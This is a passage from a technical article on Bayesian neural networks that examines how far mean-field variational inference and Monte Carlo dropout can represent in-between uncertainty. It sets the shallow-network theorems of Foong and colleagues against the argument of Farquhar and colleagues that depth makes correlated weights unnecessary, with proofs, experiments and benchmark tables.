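$$(y - m^\top x)^2 + \sum_i x_i^2 s_i .$$

The variances add a penalty that does not involve the means, so the means are free to fit the data however wide the weights become. A second layer removes this separation. In the smallest case, $f(x) = v u x$ with independent weights $u$ and $v$, the expected squared error is

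$$(y - m_v m_u x)^2 + x^2 \big(m_v^2 s_u + m_u^2 s_v + s_u s_v\big).$$

The penalty now grows with the means. If the KL term keeps the distribution of $u$ wide, training can lower the expected error by shrinking the mean of $v$, which pulls the predicted mean towards zero and away from the data. The mean-field fit gets only the uncertainty wrong in the averaging model with 1,000 weights, but in a wide network it can get the mean wrong as well.

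## What independent weights cannot express in a shallow network

In the averaging model, the mean-field family contained a distribution with exact predictions, but maximising the ELBO did not select it. In a network with one hidden layer, the family contains no such distribution for some simple data sets. The missing feature is in-between uncertainty, or higher predictive variance between two separated clusters of data than at the clusters. It matters in tasks such as mapping a quantity from scattered measurements, where many predictions fall in gaps between observations.

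A single hidden unit is enough to show why this kind of uncertainty needs dependence between weights. With the usual activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) $\psi(a) = \max(0, a)$, a unit can compute $f(x) = s \max(0, x - k)$, which is flat up to a kink at $k$ and then climbs with slope $s$. Suppose the data fix the output at 0 for $x = -1$ and at 1 for $x = 1$. A kink at −1 with slope 0.5 fits both points, and so does a kink at 0 with slope 1, but at $x = 0$ the first function gives 0.5 and the second gives 0. A posterior that keeps both functions is certain at the data and uncertain between them, but it must pair each kink with the right slope. A kink at −1 with slope 1 would give 2 at $x = 1$ instead of 1. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) make this argument with two hidden units in a workshop paper, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*. If one weight varies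 enough to move the function between the data points, other weights have to vary with it to preserve the fit, which independent weights cannot do.

### The bound for independent Gaussian weights

In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer of any width, and give all its weights and biases independent Gaussian distributions. Let $p$ and $q$ be two inputs and $r$ a point on the straight segment between them. Suppose that one of these conditions holds:

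  1. The segment passes through the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $p$ and $q$.
  2. The segment crosses the plane $x_d = 0$ at a right angle, for some input feature $d$, and $r$ is closer to that plane than both $p$ and $q$.

Then Theorem 1 gives

$$\mathbb{V}[f(r)] \le \mathbb{V}[f(p)] + \mathbb{V}[f(q)].$$

Under condition 2, $p$ and $q$ differ in only one feature, which is negative at one of them and positive at the other. With a single input feature, both conditions mean that $p$ and $q$ lie on opposite sides of zero and $r$ is nearer to zero than either. This arrangement is common because practitioners usually shift their data so that each feature averages zero.

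For example, suppose the data hold the variance to 0.01 at $x = -1$ and at $x = 1$, a standard deviation of 0.1. With independent Gaussian weights, the variance at $x = 0$ is then at most 0.02, a standard deviation of 0.14, however wide the layer is. A network with two hidden units can reach this limit. Its units have slopes of 1 and −1, biases with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and output weights of 1, with everything except the biases practically fixed. Only one unit is active at $x = 1$ and only the other at $x = -1$, so the variance at each point is 0.01. Both are active at $x = 0$, where their variances add up to 0.02. For the standard deviation at $x = 0$ to be 1, it would have to be at least 0.71 at one of the clusters, which would ruin the fit there.

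### Monte Carlo dropout

Theorem 2 concerns Monte Carlo dropout, a popular method that needs even less storage than the mean-field family. Dropout was originally a way to prevent overfitting by switching off a random selection of hidden units at each training step. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on at prediction time. The user runs the network many times on the same input, with different units switched off each time. The prediction is the average output, and the predictive variance is the variance of the outputs plus the noise variance.

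Switching off a hidden unit is the same as setting all its outgoing weights to zero, so dropout defines a distribution over weights. If the dropout probability is 0.05 and a trained weight is 2, the weight equals 2 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.19. Gal and Ghahramani treat this distribution as the variational family and the trained weights as its parameters. The expected log-likelihood then corresponds to the ordinary dropout training loss, and the KL term is approximately a penalty on the squared weights. An existing network trained with dropout can therefore be used as a variational approximation without retraining or extra parameters.

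However, the objective is not strictly an ELBO. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) point out in *Variational Bayesian dropout* that dropout puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, to which a Gaussian prior assigns probability zero. The KL divergence between the two distributions is therefore undefined. Earlier work had suggested either replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian or restricting both distributions to a fine grid. Hron and colleagues prove that both repairs lead to the same objective in the limit, after subtracting a constant that grows to infinity. This preserves the training procedure, but the resulting objective is no longer a lower bound on $\log p(D)$. They suggest that this may be why practitioners have to choose the prior's settings by validation error.

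Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the distribution that dropout uses to approximate the posterior. In a linear model with ten weights, this distribution allows only 1,024 functions, and in their example the true function was not among them. Because dropout sets weights to zero, the distribution also has many separate peaks, whatever the shape of the exact posterior.

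Theorem 2 holds however these disputes are resolved, because it concerns the distribution over weights and not the objective. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, if dropout applies to the hidden units but not to the inputs, the predictive variance is a convex function of the input. The variance between two points on a straight line is therefore never higher than the larger of the variances at those points. In the example with variance 0.01 at both clusters, dropout allows no more than 0.01 anywhere between them. The theorem has no conditions about the origin. If dropout also applies to the inputs, the variance need not be convex, but Foong and colleagues prove that the variance at the origin is still no larger than the highest variance among any set of points surrounding the origin.

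### Why the variance cannot rise in the gap

The proof of both theorems uses the form $f(x) = \sum_i w_i\, \psi(a_i(x)) + b$ for the network, where $a_i(x)$ is the weighted sum of inputs, plus a bias, that enters hidden unit $i$.

  1. The law of total variance splits the predictive variance into two parts, one from the output weights and one from the first layer:
$$\mathbb{V}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{V}[f(x) \mid \text{first layer}]\big] + \mathbb{V}\big[\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \text{first layer}]\big].$$
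  2. For any fixed first layer, the output weights are independent, so their variances simply add:
$$\mathbb{V}[f(x) \mid \text{first layer}] = \sum_i \mathbb{V}[w_i]\, \psi(a_i(x))^2 + \mathbb{V}[b].$$
Each squared activation is zero on one side of the unit's kink and a rising parabola on the other, which makes it convex. A sum of convex functions with positive coefficients is convex too.
  3. Dropout on the hidden units leaves the first layer fixed, so there is no variance from the first layer. This proves Theorem 2.
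  4. With Gaussian weights the first layer is random, but averaging convex functions gives another convex function. The contribution of the output weights at $r$ is therefore at most its value at $p$ or at $q$, whichever is higher.
  5. The first layer contributes $\sum_i \mathbb{E}[w_i]^2\, \mathbb{V}[\psi(a_i(x))]$, because the hidden units are independent of each other. These variances are not convex. With a single input, though, a unit whose average slope is positive has a variance that grows from zero to the right, and is at least as large at $x$ as at $-x$. Its variance at $r$ is therefore no larger than at the right-hand cluster. A unit with a negative average slope has a variance at $r$ no larger than at the left-hand cluster.
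  6. Some units are limited by one cluster and some by the other, so the total at $r$ is at most the sum of the variances at $p$ and $q$.

Step 5 needs the geometric conditions because the variance of $a_i$ has to be symmetric about a point on the segment. With independent weights, the variance is symmetric when every input feature either stays constant along the line or passes through zero at that point.

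Correlated output weights would add further terms to the sum in step 2:

$$2 \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, w_j)\, \psi(a_i(x))\, \psi(a_j(x)).$$

Covariances between weights can be negative, so they can cancel variance at the data while leaving it in the gap between clusters. For example, suppose the data lie in clusters at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, and the network is $f(x) = w_1 \max(0, x+1) + w_2 \max(0, x)$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ have mean 0 and variances 1 and 4. The output's variance is 0 at $x = -1$ and 1 at $x = 0$. At $x = 1$ the output is $2w_1 + w_2$, which has variance 8 if the weights are independent. A correlation of −0.99 reduces this to 0.08 and leaves the variance at $x = 0$ unchanged. Almost every function drawn is then tent-shaped, close to zero at both clusters and rising or falling between them.

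In the workshop paper, Foong and colleagues tested whether independence in the output layer was responsible by training three ReLU networks on the same two clusters. The variance was convex both in the network with independent random weights throughout and in the one with them only in the output layer. The third network had a fixed first layer and a full-covariance Gaussian on the output weights, and its variance rose between the clusters. In-between uncertainty therefore does not require a random first layer if the output weights can be correlated.

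### A direct fit and two clusters of data

A bound on the best case doesn't show how close a realistic network can get to it. Foong and colleagues tested this without using the ELBO. They fitted a Gaussian process to two clusters of one-dimensional data to get a target variance function that peaks between the clusters. They then trained networks with 50 hidden units to minimise the squared error against this target, once with independent Gaussian weights and once with dropout. Both networks had too little variance near the origin and too much away from it, and the dropout variance was almost constant.

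The theorems would not reveal a flaw in the approximations if the exact posterior also lacked in-between uncertainty, as it does in Bayesian linear regression, where even the exact predictive variance is convex. Foong and colleagues therefore compared the approximations with two references, HMC run for 250,000 samples and the infinite-width Gaussian process, on a regression problem with two inputs. The data formed clusters around $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$, so the line between the centres passed through the origin. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and the prior standard deviation of the outputs at the cluster centres was between 10 and 15. The network again had 50 hidden units.

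The two references were almost indistinguishable, and both were much more uncertain near the origin than at the data. The mean-field and dropout networks were as confident in the gap as at the clusters. In the gap, their standard deviations were often about a tenth of the Gaussian process's. At the clusters, their standard deviations were somewhat too large, as in linear models.

The agreement between the references matters because HMC can also be wrong. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, ran HMC on networks with one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units and found that it underestimated uncertainty much more than mean-field inference did. They suspect that the sampler failed to explore the whole posterior. The Gaussian process needs no sampling, so this problem cannot explain the hump that Foong and colleagues found with both methods.

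### Why better training cannot repair it

Both theorems cover every distribution in the family, so the bound holds regardless of the optimiser, prior, regulariser, temperature, amount of data or number of hidden units. When Foong and colleagues repeated the two-cluster comparison with a narrower prior, the approximations were less overconfident in the gap but more underconfident at the data. A prior could remove the mismatch altogether only if the exact posterior under it had no in-between uncertainty.

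The bound also holds when another objective replaces the ELBO, if the method still fits independent Gaussians. This applies to the diagonal form of Laplace's method and to several methods that minimise other divergences. Using more flexible distributions for single weights is also not enough. The general version of Theorem 1 allows the output weights to have any distribution with finite variance, as long as the weights from different hidden units are independent given the first layer. The approximating family is not expressive enough, and only a different family or a different network can fix this.

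### How far the theorems reach

Farquhar and colleagues, who defend independent weights in deep networks, stress that Theorem 1 comes with "very important caveats". One is its dependence on the origin. If the clusters are at $x = 1$ and $x = 3$, the theorem does not apply to the gap, and the inequality can fail. For example, suppose one hidden unit has an output weight of 1, a bias of 2.3, and a slope with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.1. Its output has a standard deviation of 0.10 at $x = 1$, 0.19 at $x = 2$ and 0.01 at $x = 3$. The variance at $x = 2$ is about 3.5 times the sum of the variances at the other two points, because uncertainty about the slope affects the output more further from zero, until the unit switches off. If the origin were moved to the middle of the gap, the bound would hold again.

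Trained mean-field networks seem to show little extra uncertainty between clusters of data, even along lines the theorem does not cover. Foong and colleagues placed pairs of clusters at random in a five-dimensional input space, where the line between them generally met neither condition. The exact Gaussian process was more uncertain in the gaps than at the data. The mean-field networks were not, and they were often more confident in the gaps. This is evidence about which solutions training selects, but it does not extend the theorem to those lines.

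The bound also weakens as the number of input features grows. Applying Theorem 1 repeatedly shows that the variance anywhere inside a box centred on the origin is at most the sum of the variances at its corners. If the variance is 0.01 at every corner, the limit is 0.04 for two features but 10.24 for ten, which hardly restricts anything. High-dimensional data rarely surround a new input like this, so the theorems matter most for problems with few features.

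The problem can still appear in real data with several features. In the workshop paper, Foong and colleagues took nine standard regression data sets and held out the middle third of the examples along each feature in turn. On seven of them, mean-field networks did about as well as a version of Laplace's method that keeps correlations, but they failed badly on the other two. On a data set about ship engines, their average log-likelihood per test example fell from 6.0 when the test examples were random to about −1,960 when they came from the gaps. A full-covariance Gaussian scored −2.0 on the same gaps but only 3.8 on random test examples, probably because it was hard to optimise.

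The proof of Theorem 2 works for any activation function whose square is convex, which includes ReLU but not the S-shaped tanh function. A mean-field tanh network in the workshop paper still had no extra uncertainty in the gap, although no theorem implies this. Activations that respond only to a small range of inputs can allow extra uncertainty there, because uncertainty about a unit that is active only in the gap has no effect at the data. Foong and colleagues cite a published example of a mean-field network with such activations that does have in-between uncertainty.

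The most important limit on these results is that they apply only to networks with one hidden layer. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers, both families can produce any continuous variance function, so a failure there would have to come from how an approximation is selected from the family. Such failures do occur, at least for dropout. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained dropout networks with two hidden layers on one-dimensional data with a gap in the middle. The variance stayed nearly constant across the gap, while a Gaussian process and a sampled Bayesian network both became less certain there. These reference models used different activations or kernels from the dropout network, so the comparison isolates the effect of the approximation less cleanly than the two-cluster experiment does. Combining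 several dropout networks trained from different random starting points restored some of the missing uncertainty.

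## Whether depth makes correlated weights unnecessary

The theorems on in-between uncertainty cover only networks with one hidden layer, and most networks in use have many more. Farquhar and colleagues object to the third premise because the extra layers in deeper networks might make up for the missing correlations. Adding layers also takes far less memory than storing correlations. Three layers of 1,000 by 1,000 independent weights take 24 megabytes, while the full covariance matrix of one such layer takes 2 terabytes.

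*Liberty or Depth* divides the argument that depth makes correlated weights unnecessary into two hypotheses. The weight distribution hypothesis is that for any network with a full-covariance distribution over its weights, there is a deeper network with independent weights and a similar predictive distribution. The true posterior hypothesis is that for any posterior predictive distribution, a sufficiently deep and wide network has a mean-field distribution over its weights that approximates it arbitrarily closely. Both hypotheses concern expressiveness, and neither implies that maximising the ELBO would select such a distribution.

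The weight distribution hypothesis also compares two different models. The deeper network has its own exact posterior, and its predictions generally differ from the shallower network's. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, accepts this and supposes that either posterior would be good enough once the networks are deep.

### Multiplying independent weights

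The argument is easiest to follow in a network without activation functions. Each layer then multiplies its input by a matrix, and the whole stack is equivalent to one matrix, the product of the layers. Take a first layer $B$ and a second layer $A$, each with four independent weights:

$$AB = \begin{pmatrix} a_{11}b_{11}+a_{12}b_{21} & a_{11}b_{12}+a_{12}b_{22} \\ a_{21}b_{11}+a_{22}b_{21} & a_{21}b_{12}+a_{22}b_{22} \end{pmatrix}.$$

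The two entries in the top row both contain $a_{11}$ and $a_{12}$, so they tend to rise and fall together when the entries of $B$ are positive. Entries in the same column share weights from $B$. Diagonally opposite entries share no weights, so they are independent.

Suppose every weight has mean 1 and variance 1. The product of two such weights has variance $2 \times 2 - 1 = 3$, and each entry of $AB$ is the sum of two such products, so its variance is 6. In the top row, $a_{11}b_{11}$ and $a_{11}b_{12}$ have covariance $\mathbb{E}[a_{11}^2] - 1 = 1$, and the terms with $a_{12}$ contribute another 1. The two entries in the top row therefore have covariance 2 and correlation $2/6 = 1/3$.

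Multiplying $AB$ on the left by a third matrix $C$ of the same kind gives $CAB$, whose entry in row $r$ and column $s$ is $\sum_{ij} c_{ri}\, a_{ij}\, b_{js}$. Each entry contains all four weights of the middle matrix $A$, so every pair of entries has those weights in common.

| | Two layers, $AB$ | Three layers, $CAB$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each entry | 6 | 36 |
| Covariance in the same row or column | 2 (correlation 0.33) | 16 (correlation 0.44) |
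| Covariance of diagonally opposite entries | 0 | 4 (correlation 0.11) |

For two entries of $M = CAB$ that share neither a row nor a column, the general formula is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(m_{rs}, m_{tu}) = \sum_{ij} \mathbb{E}[c_{ri}]\,\mathbb{E}[c_{ti}]\;\mathbb{V}[a_{ij}]\;\mathbb{E}[b_{js}]\,\mathbb{E}[b_{ju}].$$

Farquhar and colleagues use this term to prove that, with three or more layers of independent weights, every pair of entries in the product can have non-zero covariance. The covariance can be negative because the means can have either sign. It is zero when all the means are zero, as they are under the usual prior, so training has to create these correlations by moving the means of the outer layers away from zero.

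The product cannot imitate every full-covariance Gaussian. Three layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights have 6 million means and variances to adjust, and one layer's covariance matrix has 500 billion entries. It can imitate the matrix Gaussian, a cheaper distribution that several variational methods fit, in which the covariance of two weights is a number for their rows times a number for their columns. To see this, fix $C$ and $B$ and give every entry of $A$ a variance of 1. The covariance becomes

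$$\mathrm{Cov}(m_{rs}, m_{tu}) = (CC^\top)_{rt}\,(B^\top B)_{su},$$

and any pair of row and column covariance matrices has this form for some $C$ and $B$. The result is a lower bound, since random outer layers allow more complicated covariances.

Although the family contains the imitation, fixing the outer layers gives it a very low ELBO. A mean-field weight whose standard deviation is a hundredth of the prior's adds at least 4.1 nats to the KL term, so two outer matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 such weights add at least 8.2 million nats. That is more than a better fit to a modest data set could ever offset.

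### From linear layers to real networks

With ReLU activations, each draw of the weights gives a piecewise linear function. Near a given input, each ReLU multiplies its unit's value by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off. A leaky ReLU uses a small slope instead of 0. The network near that input is therefore still a product of matrices, with a diagonal matrix of these multipliers between consecutive layers. Farquhar and colleagues call this product the local product matrix and extend the covariance theorem to it.

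The extension covers activations that are never zero, such as the leaky ReLU. With ordinary ReLUs, whole layers could switch off at some input and cut the path that creates the correlations. This seems to be rare. In a network trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, about 48.5 per cent of units were on at a time. Across 100 draws of the weights at each of 10,000 test images, Farquhar and colleagues found a whole layer off in only four cases.

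A more serious limit is that the result is local. The linear region around an input differs from draw to draw, and the proof guarantees a common region of non-zero size only for a finite number of draws. In-between uncertainty depends on how functions behave at inputs that are far apart, which the covariance of a local matrix does not determine. During NeurIPS review, the meta-reviewer asked Farquhar and colleagues to check the theorems for rigour and rename them propositions, which they did in the final version.

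The activations do add one useful kind of flexibility, because they can produce distributions with several peaks even when every individual weight is Gaussian. In a three-layer leaky ReLU network, Farquhar and colleagues found such distributions for 12 of 20 randomly chosen entries of the local product matrix, and for none when they removed the activations. They attribute the peaks to different patterns of units being on or off.

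### Any mean and variance from two hidden layers

A network with one hidden layer needed output weights with a correlation near −1 to produce tent-shaped functions that were certain at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ and uncertain at $x = 0$. A second hidden layer removes that need. Let one of its units compute

$$t(x) = \max\big(0,\; \max(0, x+1) - 2\max(0, x)\big),$$

using weights with practically no variance. This function is 0 at $x=-1$, rises to 1 at $x=0$ and returns to 0 at $x=1$. If the unit's output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, the output has variance $t(x)^2$, which is 0 at the clusters and 1 between them, and all the weights are independent. The one-hidden-layer bound fails here because a unit in the second layer need not receive a straight-line function of $x$, so its squared activation need not be convex.

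Foong and colleagues generalise this idea in their Theorem 3. Choose any continuous mean function $g$ and any continuous, non-negative variance function $h$ on a bounded, closed region of inputs. Then some ReLU network with two hidden layers and independent Gaussian weights has a predictive mean and variance within any chosen error of $g$ and $h$. Their construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer:

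  1. Make the variances of all the weights before the second hidden layer very small, so that its units are almost deterministic functions of the input.
  2. Use a wide first layer to make one unit compute $g(x)$ minus its lowest value, which is never negative and so passes through the ReLU unchanged. Give this unit an output weight with mean 1 and almost no variance, and put the lowest value back through the output bias.
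  3. Make the other unit compute $\sqrt{h(x)}$, and give it an output weight $z$ with mean 0 and variance 1.

The output is then approximately $g(x) + z\sqrt{h(x)}$, which has mean $g(x)$ and variance $h(x)$.

Monte Carlo dropout needs a different construction, because dropout can switch off any hidden unit. For the mean, Foong and colleagues average many copies of the same subnetwork so that the dropout noise nearly cancels. For the variance, they use two identical units with output weights of 1 and −1. The weighted outputs sum to zero when both units are on or both are off, and otherwise only one unit contributes.

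The theorem fails at any depth if dropout also applies to the inputs. With a single input feature and a dropout probability of 0.05, dropout removes the input 5 per cent of the time, and the network's output is then the same for every input value. Foong and colleagues prove that if the predictive standard deviation is below 0.1 at two inputs, the predictive means there can differ by at most 1.3, however deep the network is.

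For Gaussian weights, Farquhar and colleagues prove a stronger result that covers the whole predictive distribution at each input, not only its mean and variance. In their proof, one unit in the first hidden layer outputs a random number that doesn't depend on the input, while the others pass the input on almost unchanged. The rest of the network converts the random number into a draw from the required distribution. For example, if the posterior predictive has two equal peaks, near −1 and 1, the network maps negative random numbers to values near −1 and positive ones to values near 1. The second hidden layer may have to be extremely wide.

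Both constructions match the predictive distribution at each input separately, but a single random number moves the outputs at all inputs together. A function drawn from the approximation that is unusually high at one input is therefore unusually high everywhere. The exact posterior generally allows functions that are high in one place and low in another. This difference matters for any quantity that combines several predictions. For example, the average of the function over a region would be far too uncertain under either construction, because deviations at different inputs could not cancel.

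Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the great width and tiny variances may give these distributions a very low ELBO, so variational inference may not find them. OATML's accompanying blog post, *Is Mean-field Good Enough for Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks?*, concedes the same and looks to experiments for evidence of whether variational inference finds them.

### Correlations in sampled posteriors

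If the weights of deep networks were already nearly independent in the posterior, the mean-field family would lose little, and no elaborate construction would be necessary. Farquhar and colleagues used HMC to look for such posteriors on the task of separating two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, with 500 training examples. They varied the number of hidden layers from one to ten and kept the number of weights at about 1,000. For each depth they ran the sampler 20 times and drew 1,000 samples per run.

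They then isolated the main peak in the samples, fitted a full-covariance Gaussian to it and found the best Gaussian with independent weights. They measured the error from assuming independence in two ways: by the KL divergence between the two Gaussians, and by comparing each Gaussian's Wasserstein distance from the samples. Wasserstein distance reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. On both measures, the error was large with one hidden layer and fell steeply with depth. OATML describes it as very small by about four layers. The pattern was similar for networks with ReLUs, leaky ReLUs or no activation function.

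This result is limited evidence for two reasons. First, Farquhar and colleagues started each chain at the optimum of a mean-field fit to help the sampler find a peak quickly, which favours peaks that suit independent weights. Second, they held the number of weights fixed, so deeper networks were also narrower. A network with one hidden layer could have roughly 300 units, while one with ten layers could have about 10 units in each, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from the effect of width.

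The covariance estimates are doubtful too. A covariance matrix for 1,000 weights has about 500,000 distinct entries, too many to estimate well from 1,000 samples. The plotted KL divergences reach tens of billions of nats, which suggests that some fitted covariance matrices were nearly singular. The Wasserstein measure is less sensitive to this problem. The accuracy of the deepest sampled ReLU networks fell from 99 to 75 per cent, though most of the decline in the KL and Wasserstein measures had already happened at smaller depths.

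In his thesis, Farquhar later examined HMC samples that another team had computed for two much larger networks. In a recurrent network that classified film reviews, the covariances were mostly diagonal, as the objection predicts. In ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers and shortcut connections between them, the covariances were also mostly diagonal in the early layers, but the weights in the middle and later layers were more correlated. Depth therefore did not consistently make the weights independent. Farquhar suggests that the shortcuts, the convolutions or the great depth might be responsible, or that the correlations might be estimation errors.

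The analysis left out every layer with more than 1,000 parameters, and those layers hold most of a ResNet-20's weights. For one of the image data sets, each chain had only 150 samples, so an estimated correlation would typically be wrong by about 0.08. In the linear averaging model with 1,000 weights, correlations of −0.0009 removed 91 per cent of the output's variance. A covariance matrix can therefore look diagonal in such a plot and still contain correlations that strongly affect the predictions.

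### Benchmarks with and without correlations

Test performance can be compared without knowing the exact posterior. If correlations matter, networks that model them should predict better. Farquhar and colleagues trained small variational networks on 100 examples to identify species of iris, with four units in each hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the full-covariance Gaussian had the lower test loss. With two or more, the mean-field Gaussian matched it. Many training runs failed, so the researchers reported the best 10 of 100 random starts for each method. The results therefore show how the two families compare when training goes well, but are weaker evidence of what a practitioner would get from one run.

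On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, they used SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to the weights an optimiser visits late in training. They fitted a diagonal version and one with some correlations to the same training runs, at a range of depths. The two versions did not differ noticeably in accuracy or likelihood. All of these networks had at least two hidden layers, so the experiment did not test shallower networks, where correlations might have helped more.

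Farquhar and colleagues compiled published results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. VOGN trains a mean-field variational posterior, and Noisy K-FAC trains a matrix Gaussian. Negative log-likelihood penalises low probability on the correct class, and calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Lower is better for both.

| Network | Method | Covariance | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
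|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | VOGN | Diagonal | 67.4% | 1.37 | 0.029 |
| ResNet-18 | Noisy K-FAC | Matrix Gaussian | 66.4% | 1.44 | 0.080 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG | Diagonal | 78.6% | 0.86 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet-161 | SWAG | Low-rank plus diagonal | 78.6% | 0.83 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG | Diagonal | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.057 |
| ResNet-152 | SWAG | Low-rank plus diagonal | 79.1% | 0.82 | 0.028 |

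Farquhar and colleagues conclude that correlations matter much less in large models. The accuracies support this, since no correlated method is more accurate than its diagonal counterpart, but the calibration figures are less favourable. In both SWAG comparisons, which hold the rest of the method fixed, including correlations cut the calibration error by half or more. The diagonal method is better calibrated only in the ResNet-18 pair, the only one trained by variational inference, and there the training algorithms differ as well as the covariances. On the smaller CIFAR-10 data set, with an older network called VGG-16, the correlated variational method was slightly more accurate, with 89.4 per cent for Noisy K-FAC and 88.3 per cent for Bayes by Backprop.

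Classification accuracy is a crude test of uncertainty. Suppose a two-class network's output before conversion to a probability has mean 3 and standard deviation 3. The averaged probability of the favoured class is then about 0.8. If an approximation reduces the standard deviation to 0.3, that probability rises to 0.95. The network makes the same decision either way, so the tenfold error in the standard deviation affects the likelihood and calibration but not the accuracy.

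### Deep networks on small regression problems

Foong and colleagues tested selection more directly by comparing predictions with those of the infinite-width Gaussian process, which can be computed. They reused the two-input regression problem with clusters around $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ and trained networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units each. At 300 points along the line through the clusters, they divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by the approximation's. A ratio of 1 means the two agree, and a ratio of 10 means the approximation is overconfident by a factor of ten. HMC agreed closely with the Gaussian process at one and two hidden layers, the only depths at which they could run it reliably.

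The errors found with one hidden layer persisted in deeper networks. Mean-field inference and dropout were still often overconfident by a factor of about ten between the clusters, and somewhat underconfident at the clusters. Narrowing the prior again reduced overconfidence in the gap but increased underconfidence at the data, especially in the deeper networks. Foong and colleagues also trained networks with three hidden layers on randomly placed clusters in five dimensions, and both methods again had too little uncertainty in the gaps.

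Two hidden layers can express the right variance, so the failure had to come from the optimiser or the objective. To find out which, Foong and colleagues first fitted the mean and variance of a network with two hidden layers directly to those of the Gaussian process for 50,000 steps. They then shifted from this target to the ELBO, a tenth at a time, and finished with 100,000 steps on the ELBO alone. By the end, the network had lost its in-between uncertainty. Dropout networks also lost it when trained on their own objective.

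This is the clearest evidence against relying on depth, because the network started with the right predictions and lost them when trained on the ELBO. The result resembles that of the averaging model, in which the independent Gaussian with exact predictions had a lower ELBO than one that almost ignored the data. The experiment does not rule out that some other distribution has good predictions and a higher ELBO but could not be reached by training from this starting point.

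Farquhar and colleagues obtained some in-between uncertainty from variational training. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 units on 1,500 observations of a sine curve in two clusters. Its uncertainty rose between the clusters, though less than under HMC, while a network with one hidden layer showed almost no rise. However, they reweighted the prior against the data with a temperature of 65, chosen from a range of 0.1 to 100, so training did not maximise the ordinary ELBO. They present this single run as proof that such networks exist.

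Foong and colleagues then tested whether the errors matter in a practical task, active learning, in which a model chooses which examples to label next, usually those it is most uncertain about. The experiment used the ship-engine data, which have 14 input features and 11,934 examples. Each model began with five random examples and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the one with the highest predictive variance. For comparison, the same models learned from randomly chosen examples. The table gives the root-mean-square test error, averaged over 20 repetitions, on a scale where always predicting the mean scores about 1.

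| Method | Choice of examples | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Active | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | Active | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | Active | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Dropout | Random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

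Choosing examples by uncertainty reduced the Gaussian process's error to about a third, but it made the error of the mean-field network with one hidden layer six times larger. The data form clusters at different distances from the origin. The mean-field network was overconfident about the clusters nearest the origin, which lie between the others, so it never sampled them and kept choosing examples from distant clusters.

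With four hidden layers, active selection no longer harmed the mean-field network, but it gave no measurable benefit over random selection. The gap closed partly because the network's error when trained on randomly chosen examples rose from 0.15 to 0.32. The Gaussian process's corresponding error rose only from 0.12 to 0.16, so most of the network's deterioration seems to come from the approximation.

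Farquhar's thesis warns that active learning can be a misleading test of a posterior, because choosing examples biases the training data in ways unrelated to the quality of the approximation. The Gaussian process was subject to the same bias and still benefited from active learning, so the bias probably doesn't explain the mean-field failure here.

### Why the two groups reach different conclusions

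Farquhar and colleagues point out that none of the theorems conflict. Foong and colleagues ask whether the approximation gives the same predictions as exact inference with the same prior, while Farquhar and colleagues mostly ask whether modelling correlations improves test performance or brings a Gaussian closer to sampled weights. A mean-field network could match exact inference poorly and still classify photographs as accurately as a correlated one, particularly if the correlated approximation was also far from exact.

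The experiments also differ in scale. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the active-learning networks saw at most 55 training examples, whereas practitioners usually apply mean-field inference to large data sets. With plentiful data, there is less posterior uncertainty to misrepresent, and test images rarely fall in a clear gap between two clusters. But exact references are available only for small problems, so nobody has measured whether the tenfold overconfidence occurs in a network of ImageNet size.

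The two groups also used different priors. Farquhar and colleagues gave every weight a prior standard deviation of 1 in the crescents, iris and sine-curve experiments. Foong and colleagues reduced the standard deviation as layers widened, to keep the prior over functions reasonable. The same architecture therefore had a different exact posterior for each group, so a finding that one posterior was nearly diagonal may not apply to the other.

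More recently, Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, deliberately replace each weight matrix with the product of two thin matrices whose entries are independent Gaussians. As in the two-layer example, weights in the same row or column become correlated. At rank 15, a 1,000 by 1,000 layer has 30,000 random entries instead of a million. On tabular, text, time-series and image data, the method often predicted better than ordinary mean-field inference and was much better at detecting inputs unlike the training data. This supports the idea that products of independent weights can be useful, but the improvement could also come from restricting the functions a layer can compute or from having far fewer random weights in the KL term.

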